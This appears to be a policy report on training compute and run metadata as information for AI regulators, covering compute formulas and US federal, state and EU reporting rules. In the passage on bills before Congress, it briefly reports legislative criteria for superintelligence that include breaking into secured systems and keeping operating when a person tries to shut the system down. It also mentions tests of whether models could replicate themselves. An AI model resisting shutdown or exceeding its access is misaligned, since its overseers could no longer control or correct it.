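# Training Compute, Run Metadata and Chip Usage as Information for AI Regulators

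## What run metadata is and how training compute is calculated

Run metadata is information about an AI model's training that a developer can disclose without giving anyone access to the model. It includes training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used in training), the run's start and end dates, the type, number and location of the chips, their energy use, and the stage the run has reached. Training compute is the best known of these because laws in the United States and the European Union use it to decide which developers must report to a government.

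Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, points out that a company about to spend a great deal of money on a run already knows when, where and how it will carry it out, so recording this run metadata adds little to the cost. The value of the metadata is harder to judge. A government that worries about advanced AI mostly wants to know about the finished model, such as whether it could help someone attack a computer network or build a biological weapon, and whether its developer has it under control. Run metadata describes only how the model was made.

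Specialists disagree about how well training compute indicates a model's capabilities. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that it is currently the most suitable measure for identifying models that deserve oversight, but too crude to determine what safeguards a model needs. Critics object that smaller models often outperform larger ones. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) partly accept that objection in a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, whose main title is also *Training Compute Thresholds*, but still recommend compute for identifying the ten or twenty most advanced models.

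### How developers train a frontier model

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and an architecture, which is the fixed pattern of calculations the model uses to process text. Training adjusts the parameters. The developer splits a huge body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and feeds them through the model. In the forward pass, the model predicts each next token. The backward pass then compares the prediction with the actual token and calculates how to change each parameter to reduce the error. This cycle repeats over trillions of tokens.

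Training a large model takes an enormous number of simple arithmetic operations. The H100, an Nvidia chip widely used for training, can perform just under 10^15 operations a second at its peak. A single H100 running continuously at that speed would need more than 3,000 years to perform 10^26 operations, so developers link thousands of chips into a cluster that works on one model at the same time. Meta used 16,384 H100s to train Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, and in July of that year the AI company xAI became the first to bring 100,000 of them together, at a site in Memphis. Since chips differ in speed, analysts often convert a mixed stock into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same total performance.

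Training has two stages. In pre-training, the long first stage, the model learns to predict text in general. In post-training, the developer refines the model to follow instructions or reason through hard problems, for instance with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps databases of AI models, estimates that pre-training made up 90–99% of training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act. Post-training's share has grown since, which is one of several reasons a single total can leave out work that matters.

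A training run also accounts for only part of a developer's chip usage, meaning all the chip-hours the developer uses and the kinds of work it uses them for. The developer runs experiments too and, once a model is on sale, needs inference compute, the operations used to answer users.

### What each item of metadata records

Training compute is the total number of operations used in training, which newcomers easily confuse with a computer's speed. In *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues compare training compute to the distance a car has travelled, and a chip's performance, in operations per second, to the car's speed. Heim and Koessler give the example of one A100, an older Nvidia chip with a peak of 3.12 × 10^14 operations per second, which performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed.

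The dates and duration show when and for how long the chips worked on the model. Training a current large model usually takes two to four months, according to Erben and colleagues. Knowing the expected end date lets testers in government institutes keep staff free for the weeks after training finishes. The type and number of chips show the size of the cluster. The site and its owner show which company is responsible for the run and which buildings a national cybersecurity agency might need to help protect.

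Energy use depends largely on the number of chips and the power each one draws. Epoch AI's methods document, *Estimation*, calculates peak power draw by multiplying the power of one chip by the number of chips, by 1.82 for the rest of the server hardware, and by a factor for cooling and other losses in the building (1.08 in 2025). For 100,000 H100s at 700 watts each, that comes to about 138 megawatts. Ninety days at that level would use about 300 gigawatt-hours, but a real run would use less because it would not draw peak power throughout.

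Run milestones are the dates on which a run starts, pauses, crosses a legal compute threshold and finishes. How early a regulator hears of them matters because a developer learns more about a run as its start approaches. Erben and colleagues describe the stages. Three to twelve months before the start, while planning the infrastructure, a developer knows the most compute it could use and has a rough, very uncertain idea of the model's size. One to three months before, it has an architecture and an approximate amount of data. Two to six weeks before, it runs small scaling experiments to improve its estimates, and in the last few days to two weeks it commits the chips and fixes the configuration. From then on it can forecast total compute well, but it has the exact figure only when the run finishes, typically two to six months after the start.

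Erben and colleagues recommend notification when a developer commits to a training run. The notice could contain the cluster's specification, the expected efficiency, the method and assumptions behind the compute estimate, the shortest and longest plausible durations, and a timeline with milestones. They add that it may be of limited use for judging risk, since the model has not been trained yet. They also warn that the concept of a run with a start and an end may become less applicable, because some developers could start updating their models continuously.

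### Calculating compute from chips and time

There are two standard ways to arrive at the total. The hardware method starts from the machine. In the notation of the guidelines that the European Commission (2025) issued to developers, it reads

C = N × L × H × U

where C is training compute, N the number of chips, L the length of the run in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip in operations per second, and U the utilisation, the share of peak speed that the chips achieve on average.

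Utilisation is the least obvious of the four. No cluster reaches its peak for long, because chips wait for data to move through memory and some calculations cannot begin until others have finished. Erben and colleagues give a range of 20% to 60% for language models, and Epoch AI puts large runs at around 30–50%. Hardware failures are frequent but have a smaller effect. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, something fails about every half hour. Llama 3's training had a failure roughly every three hours, but the estimated loss of utilisation was only 1%.

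A training run might use 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, at 35% utilisation for 90 days. The cluster's peak speed is 10^5 × 10^15, or 10^20 operations a second, and at 35% utilisation it achieves 3.5 × 10^19. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the cluster performs about 3.0 × 10^24 operations a day and about 2.7 × 10^26 in 90 days. The run passes the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations after a little over three days, and the 2023 US executive order's threshold of 10^26 after about 33 days. A regulator who learned of the run only when it passed the second threshold would have about 57 days left before it ended.

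Utilisation of 25% or 45%, with everything else unchanged, moves the results as follows.

| Utilisation | Operations per day | Total after 90 days | Days to reach 10^25 | Days to reach 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2.2 × 10^24 | 1.9 × 10^26 | 4.6 | 46 |
| 35% | 3.0 × 10^24 | 2.7 × 10^26 | 3.3 | 33 |
| 45% | 3.9 × 10^24 | 3.5 × 10^26 | 2.6 | 26 |

The total shifts by about 29% either way, just within the 30% margin of error that the Commission allows in developers' estimates. The difference has no legal consequence for this run, since all three totals are well above 10^26, but it would for a smaller one. With 40,000 chips instead of 100,000, the 90-day total is 1.1 × 10^26 at 35% utilisation and 0.8 × 10^26 at 25%, so a modest error in estimating utilisation would put the run on the wrong side of the 10^26 threshold.

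The number format can matter more. Chips typically run about twice as fast at 8-bit precision as at the usual 16-bit, according to Erben and colleagues. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, favours the same rule in its *Issue Brief* on measuring compute. The same chips running for the same number of days can therefore yield totals that differ by a factor of two. An estimate made from the chips and dates without knowing the number format is less precise than the formula suggests.

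Most published figures omit something needed for the calculation. In one of the Commission's worked examples, the developer of a small language model had reported 370,000 hours on H100s but nothing about efficiency. The Commission assumed 50% utilisation and calculated 6.5 × 10^23 operations, about a fifteenth of the EU threshold. If a developer adds chips partway through training, it applies the formula to each period and sums the results.

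### Calculating compute from parameters and tokens

The parameter method ignores the machine and counts the arithmetic that the model requires:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here P is the number of active parameters and D is the number of training tokens, counting a token again each time the developer reuses it. The factor of six is the approximate number of operations per active parameter per token. The forward pass takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and the backward pass takes about four.

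A model with 10^12 active parameters and 2 × 10^13 training tokens therefore needs 6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^26 operations. The 100,000-chip cluster described above, at 35% utilisation, would finish that work in about 40 days. A model with twice the parameters and half the tokens would need the same number of operations, so a regulator cannot work out either figure from the total alone and has to ask for it separately.

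The word "active" matters in the definition because many large models use an architecture called mixture-of-experts, in which each token passes through only some of the parameters. If the model in the example used a tenth of its 10^12 parameters on each token, its total would be a tenth as large, or 1.2 × 10^25. A press release could still truthfully describe both models as having a trillion parameters.

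The formula is also approximate because it omits part of the computation for attention, the mechanism by which a language model relates the tokens of a text to one another. The omitted part grows with the length of the text. Erben and colleagues tested the effect on Llama 3.1 405B, which did about 5% of its training on texts of 131,000 tokens. The formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations, about 6% less than the 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed calculation. For a run near a legal threshold, the uncertainty about utilisation is several times larger than this gap.

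The two methods give similar answers when all the inputs are available, and typically agree to within a factor of two even when some are guesses. Epoch AI uses the parameter method in its own database whenever it can, because a hardware estimate usually involves a guess about utilisation. The Frontier Model Forum accepts both methods but also considers the parameter method more precise. Erben and colleagues recommend the hardware method for regulation because it is simple, works the same way whatever training technique a developer uses, and does not require the developer to disclose its architecture or dataset size, which companies guard more closely than their utilisation rates. Epoch AI often has to work from limited published information, but a developer knows its own utilisation, so the hardware method's main weakness largely disappears when the company supplies the figures.

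Both calculations can be done before training begins, but the parameter method then assumes that the run will go to plan, and the hardware method relies on a forecast of utilisation. After the run, a developer can replace the forecast with a measurement, though Erben and colleagues stress that the measurement is still approximate, because software settings and the chips' instruction sets affect the count. Heim and Koessler argue that the exact method of measurement is not critical, because the compute of the largest runs is growing about fourfold a year.

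### What a regulator can hold, from cheapest to most intrusive

Run metadata is the least burdensome kind of information a regulator can ask a developer for. The main drawback for the developer is commercial. Belfield notes that dates and compute figures could give competitors insight into costs, performance and release plans, and therefore suggests that a developer might share some of them only with its home government.

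Safety documents require more work from the developer than run metadata does. In them, the developer describes what it expects a model to be able to do, which risks it has considered, how it will watch for surprises during training, how it protects the model against theft and who will test it. Belfield's proposed list of disclosures before a run includes both kinds of information. A company can report a start date as a plain fact, but it has to judge a model's expected capabilities before it can share them. Full details of security measures could also help an attacker if they became public.

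Test results come from capability evaluations, in which testers send a model questions or tasks through an interface, much as a customer would, and score its responses. Testers don't need to know how the model works inside, but they do need expertise, time and a model that already exists. Because thorough testing takes so much time and expertise, developers have to choose where to focus it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) covers methods for identifying which training runs warrant more extensive evaluation, and it treats planned increases in model size as one factor in when to test. Information that is easy to obtain can therefore help developers decide where to focus their testing. Pistillo and colleagues make the same case for regulators, proposing a compute threshold as a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny.

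Model internals are the most intrusive kind of information. They consist of the model's weights (its trained parameters), its activations (the intermediate values it computes while running) and its training data. Companies and governments worry about theft of the weights because anyone who obtains them can run the model without its developer. Companies have often described their training data as a commercial secret.

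The EU's rules escalate in a similar way. The Commission has said that its AI Office will proceed in stages, encouraging informal contact while a model is still in training. The rules also provide formal powers to request information and evaluate the model itself, with fines from August 2026. Developers that don't join an approved code of practice may face more requests for information and for access to evaluate their models, because the office will know less about how they comply.

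These kinds of information are ordered by cost and intrusiveness, but a more intrusive kind does not necessarily replace a cheaper one. For example, a regulator with full access to one company's model learns nothing from it about a cluster that another company is building. The value of each kind depends on which of five things a government wants to find out.

1. Who is training at frontier scale, and where? Belfield describes governments as wanting reassurance that nobody is conducting secret or unsafe frontier runs within their jurisdiction.
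2. Which models are likely to be among the most capable? An approximate answer is enough here, since the purpose is to decide where to look more closely.
3. What dangerous things can a model do? This concerns specific abilities, such as finding flaws in software or giving useful help with a pathogen, and overall capability may be a poor guide to any one of them.
4. Does the model behave, and is it guarded, as its developer says? Two models with the same abilities can differ greatly in how readily they refuse a harmful request, or in how hard their weights are to steal.
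5. Are the developer's statements true? The question applies to every kind of information, run metadata included, because the company that reports 35% utilisation over 90 days is usually also the one that kept the logs.

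## Federal reporting rules in the United States

In October 2023 President Joe Biden ordered companies that exceeded a compute threshold to report on their training runs, computing clusters and safety tests. President Donald Trump revoked that order on the day he returned to office in January 2025. Since June 2026 his administration has instead invited developers of frontier models to let government specialists test the models before release. Congress has not passed a law on the subject, but members have introduced or drafted several bills, and the leading ones would set a compute threshold.

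### Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to begin requiring reports from two groups (Federal Register, 2023). The first was companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models". These are broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health. The second was any company or individual that acquired, built or possessed a very large computing cluster.

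Model developers had to keep the government informed about their current and planned training activities and the security measures protecting them. They also had to report who owned and held the model's weights, how they protected the weights, and how the model performed in red-team tests, in which testers try to bring out dangerous behaviour. The National Institute of Standards and Technology was due to write guidance for these tests. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on whether the model could help with biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, use software to influence real or virtual events, or replicate itself.

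Cluster owners had to report only the cluster's existence, location and total computing power.

The order needed a way to identify dual-use models before anyone had tested them. It left the technical conditions to the Secretary of Commerce and set interim ones for the meantime:

- For models in general, training with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations.
- For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA or proteins, more than 10^23 operations.
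- For clusters, a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations a second for AI training, with all the machines in a single data centre and networking of over 100 gigabits a second between them.

The cluster threshold corresponds to about 100,000 H100s at their usual 16-bit peak speed. No company had assembled that many when Biden signed the order. A cluster of that size could pass 10^26 operations in about a month, so the thresholds for models and clusters roughly match, but they cover different companies. A developer with 40,000 H100s at 35% utilisation would pass 10^26 operations after about 83 days and would have to report the run but not the cluster. A cloud company that rented out 100,000 H100s would have to report the cluster even if it trained nothing itself and so had no run to report.

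The biological threshold is a thousand times lower than the general one. A cluster of 1,000 H100s at 35% utilisation would cross it in a little over three days, so the threshold could cover organisations far smaller than the big AI companies. The order gave no reason for the lower figure, but its drafters presumably thought that a model trained on genetic or protein sequences could be dangerous at a much smaller size than a general language model.

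In section 4.2, Biden also directed the Secretary of Commerce to propose regulations requiring US cloud providers to report any foreign customer who used their services to train a large model that could be useful for malicious cyber activity. Providers would have to disclose at least the customer's identity and the existence of the run. The interim definition of such a model combined the other two thresholds, requiring both 10^26 operations and a cluster of 10^20 operations a second. This was the only part of section 4.2 in which someone other than the developer would have reported information about a run.

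### The mandatory survey of January 2024

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that also administers export controls, was responsible for collecting reports. On 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline, the Bureau sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop potential dual-use foundation models.

The reporting requirement's legal basis was section 705 of the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the President collect information from industry for national defence. Bullock (2024), in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, notes that the government had mostly used section 705 for one-off studies of particular industries, including a 1994 study of artificial intelligence.

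The survey's results do not appear to be public and probably will not be, because the Defense Production Act prohibits the government from disclosing information collected this way unless the President determines that withholding it would harm national defence. The closest thing to a public finding is the Bureau's estimate, eight months later, that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds for models and clusters. The Bureau also said that the 10^26 threshold was higher than the training compute of all or virtually all models in use, citing a count of large models that Epoch AI had compiled from public information.

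Confidentiality probably made companies more willing to answer fully. It also means that nobody outside the government can tell whether officials learned anything from the survey that they could not have found in Epoch AI's database.

### The proposed rule of September 2024

On 11 September 2024 the Bureau proposed replacing the single survey with regular reports (Federal Register, 2024). The proposal covered US citizens and permanent residents, organisations formed under US law and their foreign branches, and anyone located in the United States. They would have to notify the Bureau of any training run above 10^26 operations, or any cluster above 10^20 operations a second, that was under way or planned for the next six months.

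The Bureau's proposed definition of a cluster dropped the order's condition that all the machines be in one data centre and raised the networking speed threshold from 100 to 300 gigabits a second. A company that joined several buildings into one cluster with links faster than 300 gigabits a second would therefore have had to report it under the proposal but not under the order. The proposal would not have covered a cluster with links of 200 gigabits a second.

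In counting compute, a multiplication followed by an addition was two operations, and training included fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback as well as pre-training. Cluster owners had to calculate peak speed without sparsity, a technique that speeds up a chip by skipping calculations with zeros. The Bureau left the lower threshold for biological models to a separate survey.

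Notifications were due by email on 15 April, 15 July, 15 October and 15 January. A notification on 15 April had to include everything planned up to 15 October. The Bureau would then send questions, which the company had 30 days to answer. It had 14 days to correct an incomplete answer and seven days to reply to requests for clarification. A company that had reported once but had nothing further to report had to confirm this in each of the next seven quarters, so the Bureau would know that it had stopped large-scale training and had not just stopped reporting.

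This schedule gives the government useful notice of runs planned well ahead. If a developer has settled its plans by the spring for a run starting on 1 September, it reports the run on 15 April, four and a half months in advance. At that point, even the developer could say little about the model.

The schedule works badly for a run planned at short notice. A developer that decided on 20 April to start a 90-day run on 1 May would not have to report it until 15 July, about two weeks before the run ended. Even if the Bureau sent its questions the same day, the answers would not be due until 14 August, after training had finished.

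#### Which items were metadata

The order and the proposed rule mixed several kinds of information.

| Item | Kind of information |
|---|---|
| A current or planned run above 10^26 operations | Run metadata |
| A cluster's existence, location and total computing power | Run metadata |
| A foreign cloud customer's identity and the existence of its run | Run metadata, supplied by the cloud provider |
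| Who owns and holds the weights | A plain fact about the model |
| Security of the training process and the weights | Safety documents |
| Results of red-team tests | Test results |
| Steps taken to meet safety objectives | Safety documents |
| Other information about safety, reliability or national security | Open-ended |

Neither text obliged a company to give the government access to the model or its internals.

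The proposed rule required little metadata. A company had to report that a run would exceed 10^26 operations, but not the total number, so a run of 1.1 × 10^26 operations and one ten times larger could have produced the same notification. The Bureau's list of mandatory topics for its follow-up questions also omitted a cluster's location and total computing power, although the order required companies to report both. The Bureau could still have asked for all of this information, since it reserved the right to go beyond the list.

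The Bureau's stated reasons for wanting information help to explain this emphasis. Because the Defense Production Act concerns national defence, the Bureau argued that military suppliers would come to depend on these models, so the government needed to know how many companies were developing them, planned to, or had the hardware to do so. Run metadata can show this. The Bureau also wanted to know whether the models were reliable enough for military equipment, whether hostile actors could disable or manipulate them, and whether an adversary could use them to develop weapons. For those purposes it asked for test results and descriptions of security measures, and it used compute mainly to identify which companies to question.

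#### Burden and objections

The Bureau estimated that the reports would take all companies combined 5,000 hours a year. Split equally among 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly two months of one employee's time. Most of that time would presumably go into answering questions about security and testing, because the quarterly notification could be a short email. The Bureau described all the companies likely to be affected as well-resourced technology firms.

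Leading developers did not object to mandatory reporting in principle. According to Bullock, Anthropic asked to report twice a year instead of four times, and wanted more time to answer questions and secure handling of the answers. OpenAI wanted the Bureau to request only standardised information relevant to national security. This request addressed the most open-ended part of the proposal, under which the Bureau could keep adding topics.

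The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a libertarian advocacy group, raised a more fundamental objection, arguing that the Defense Production Act is an emergency law that the government should not use in ordinary times for purposes unrelated to defence production. Bullock thinks this is a reasonable policy objection but a weak legal one, since the Act defines national defence broadly enough to include critical infrastructure and presidents of both parties have used it for matters such as energy supply. He also points out that a government has to learn which information is worth collecting, and that regular reports would help officials do so. Voluntary promises don't offer the same opportunity, because each company decides what to share and when.

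Bullock expected the Bureau to adopt some version of the rule unless the next president changed course. Trump revoked Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, which removed the instruction behind the proposal but left the Defense Production Act in place. The Bureau does not appear to have issued a final rule, though it is less clear whether it formally withdrew the proposal. In August 2026, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI* (De Mooy, 2026) called 10^26 operations the previous federal threshold.

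### Voluntary testing under Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order contains no compute threshold. It directed several agencies to develop, within 60 days, a classified process for measuring the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency decides when a model's results make it a "covered frontier model".

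A developer can ask the government whether its model qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. The order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence or permit for AI models. The order is narrower than an earlier version that Trump had planned to sign in May. According to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026), he called off that signing at the last minute, reportedly after several prominent technology executives objected.

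Under Order 14110 of 2023 and the rule proposed to implement it, the Commerce Department would have known in advance about most US training runs above 10^26 operations, but it would have relied on the companies' own accounts of what the models could do. Under the 2026 order, government specialists can test a model themselves, but only for cyber capabilities, only after it exists, and only if its developer agrees. If a developer does not take part, the government learns nothing about it from the order, including whether it has a large run under way.

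The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies similar weaknesses. Major developers might decline to participate, the criteria might cover too few models, or the review might be too short to find the risks. The paper adds that participating companies may face more probing questions about their architecture, training data and red-team results, so the voluntary process could still collect much of the information the 2024 rule would have required. Sensitive model details held in federal systems would also be a target for attackers.

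The administration has not published its criteria. A White House official confirmed that the framework was final but did not describe its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. De Mooy objects that a developer cannot predict, before a training run finishes, whether the government will want to review the model. She compares this with export controls, where the government has long published technical limits, such as encryption key length, while classifying its assessment methods. She suggests that the government could do the same for AI by publishing a compute or capability threshold and keeping the tests secret. She wants capability tests and checks for changes made after training to accompany any such threshold, and does not regard compute in itself as a measure of risk.

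De Mooy also complains that the process is less voluntary than it looks. In the two months after the order, an export control order shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 under restrictions for two weeks. About 100 organisations had early access to models under unpublished selection criteria. The administration also reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, to stop publishing its assessments. Outsiders therefore cannot compare what the government learns from testing with what it would have learned from compute reports.

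In September 2026, Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed an accord that relies largely on voluntary measures, including internal and external auditors to assess safety. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) notes that the accord left open the possibility of future regulation, although Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself.

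### Bills before Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. The bill defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same figure as in Order 14110 (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The total includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other substantial modification by the developer.

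Heavier duties depend on a developer's revenue and AI spending as well as its compute. A frontier developer is "large" if, over the previous three years, it had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It is "very large" if it had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion over the same period.

The bill uses compute to determine which developers it covers, but it would not require them to include training compute, training dates, chips or cluster locations in their main reports. Before releasing a model, a developer would publish its release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions, along with the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk and their results. Large developers would also file an annual statement with the Commerce Department giving their name, addresses, main owners and contacts.

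A developer would therefore decide for itself whether it had crossed the threshold. The Commerce Department would learn that the company was covered but not how large its runs were, and it might learn this late. Once the law had been in force for a year, a company newly qualifying as a large frontier developer would have 90 days to file its statement. If it qualified by starting its first run above the threshold, it could finish a 90-day run before the statement was due. The 2024 proposal would usually have required notice before the run began.

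The bill goes much further than the 2024 proposal in other respects. Large developers would have to send the department a summary of the risks from their internal use of frontier models, normally every three months. They would also have to pay for an annual audit of whether they follow their own safety framework. Frontier developers of any size would have to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. Very large developers would have to give a licensed verification organisation access to the records, staff and systems it reasonably needed to judge whether their safety measures were adequate. That organisation could presumably examine training logs, but the government would receive its report and not necessarily the logs.

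The bill would also create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would review the compute threshold at least every two years and could raise it but not lower it. Raising the threshold would help if ordinary models came to exceed 10^26 operations, but not if developers learned to build dangerous models with less compute.

The FRONTIER Act grew out of a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act, which its two sponsors released for comment on 4 June (Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). According to De Mooy, that draft uses the same compute threshold and combines it with transparency requirements, independent audits and security testing.

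Other members of Congress have proposed measures that are not based on compute. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, defines superintelligence by what a system can do. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists several of its criteria, including the ability to speed up AI research, break into secured systems and keep operating when a person tries to shut it down. A regulator could not check any of these from run metadata. The law firm also describes a proposal by Senator Mark Warner to have the National Institute of Standards and Technology test AI models. His separate bill on data centres would require their owners to disclose energy use.

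Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The new majorities make federal legislation more likely, but Trump remains president and, AP reports, has resisted anything that might hinder the industry. The FRONTIER Act has stayed in committee since its introduction. Bills lapse at the end of each Congress, so its supporters will have to reintroduce it in January 2027.

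Trahan has already begun to rewrite the proposal. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), her outline of 19 November would let states keep laws stricter than the federal one, whereas the original would have stopped them from imposing new substantive obligations in areas such as audits and incident reporting. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that Obernolte has not yet agreed to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him.

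Her version would also require disclosures and audits concerning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. To judge how far this has gone at a company, a regulator would probably want to know how much of its chip usage goes to research that AI systems run themselves. Trahan had not released the full text by the end of November, so it was not yet clear whether developers would have to report such information.

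## State frontier laws and the EU rules

A law can use training compute as a threshold, so that developers take on certain duties once they train a model with more than a set number of operations. It can also require developers to report how much compute they used, along with other run metadata such as dates and energy use. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that use compute only as a threshold. The European Union's AI Act does both, and its main threshold is ten times lower.

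A coverage threshold alone gives a regulator as little information about a run's size as the 2024 federal proposal would have, and none about its dates or site. California officials may not even receive formal notice that a company has passed the threshold.

### Whom the state laws cover

Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law. She signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. The New York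 and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

California's SB 53, as reproduced in the AGORA database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, general-purpose foundation model that took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations to train. As in the FRONTIER Act, the total includes the developer's later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. A company that pre-trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and then uses 1.5 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning has therefore trained a frontier model, although neither stage reached the threshold alone.

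The amended RAISE Act uses the same wording (New York State Senate, 2026). Illinois closely follows the other two states' definitions and thresholds, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

A company becomes a frontier developer under these definitions as soon as it starts training a model for which it intends to use that much compute. The 100,000-chip run described earlier would pass 10^26 operations after 33 days, but its developer would qualify on the first day.

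The definitions are less clear when one company modifies another's model. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and releases the weights, and a second company adds 2 × 10^25 operations. The total is now 1.1 × 10^26. But the California and New York laws define a frontier developer by the compute that "the person has used, or intends to use", and neither company has used more than 10^26 operations. Read literally, the laws impose no duties on either company for this model.

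All three states add a revenue test. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, and most duties apply only to large developers. According to an analysis of SB 53 for the California Assembly, developers that meet only the compute test just have to provide a high-level transparency report.

New York originally planned a different test. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* describes the version Hochul signed in December 2025, which defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost of more than $100 million. A large developer was one that had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for such models. The law also covered models trained by distillation, in which a developer uses a frontier model or its output to train a smaller one with similar abilities, if the compute cost more than $5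 million.

The amendment dropped these provisions. A start-up that has spent $200 million on training but has not sold anything would have been a large developer under the original law but is not one now. Distilled models are also outside the law unless they pass 10^26 operations themselves, even though distillation is one of the main ways to get strong performance from relatively little compute.

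*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), notes that the California and New York laws impose duties only on model developers. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, which never became law, would also have covered companies that supply compute. Biden's 2023 order would have required cloud providers to report on some foreign customers. The state laws give regulators no comparable source of information about a training run besides the developer.

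### What developers file with the states

Large frontier developers in California must publish a safety framework describing how they assess catastrophic risk, when they apply safeguards, how they protect unreleased weights and how they use outside evaluators. They must review it at least once a year and, within 30 days of any material change, publish the new version with a justification.

Any frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model. The report covers much the same items as the one in the FRONTIER Act, including the release date and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. New York requires the same framework and report.

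Developers send other information to the state privately. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, large developers in California send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. In New York, the summaries go to the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), a new body within the Department of Financial Services. DIGIT's current guidance gives developers 30 days after the end of each calendar quarter to file, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. In Illinois, the summaries go to the state's emergency management agency, according to Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026).

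Frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents, within 15 days in California and within 72 hours in New York and Illinois. In California and New York, they have 24 hours to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not require a developer to report how many operations a training run used, when it started, how long it took, which chips it used or where they were. The only date in the transparency report is the release date. Illinois appears not to require these details either, since the summary of the final bill in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* lists frameworks, transparency reports, audits, risk summaries and incident reports, but no run metadata. Developers can volunteer compute figures in the model documentation they publish, and California encourages them to follow or exceed industry best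 practice.

A developer could therefore start a 90-day run on 1 February 2027, finish on 2 May, use the model internally from then on and release it on 1 July without telling any of the three states about the run. The transparency report would be due on 1 July. If the developer had assessed the risks of internal use in May, its summary of that assessment would not be due in New York until 30 July, four weeks after the release.

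#### Redactions and penalties

Developers can redact the documents they publish to protect trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. The original RAISE Act would have let state officials see the unredacted safety plans, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*. The amended act and SB 53 require developers to keep the full text but do not expressly give officials access to it, so officials would presumably need an investigation or a lawsuit to get it.

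The confidential filings don't go through this process. Both states exempt incident reports and internal-use summaries from their public records laws, so a state that collected compute totals could keep them confidential too. The trade-secret argument is therefore stronger against publishing these totals than against giving them to a regulator.

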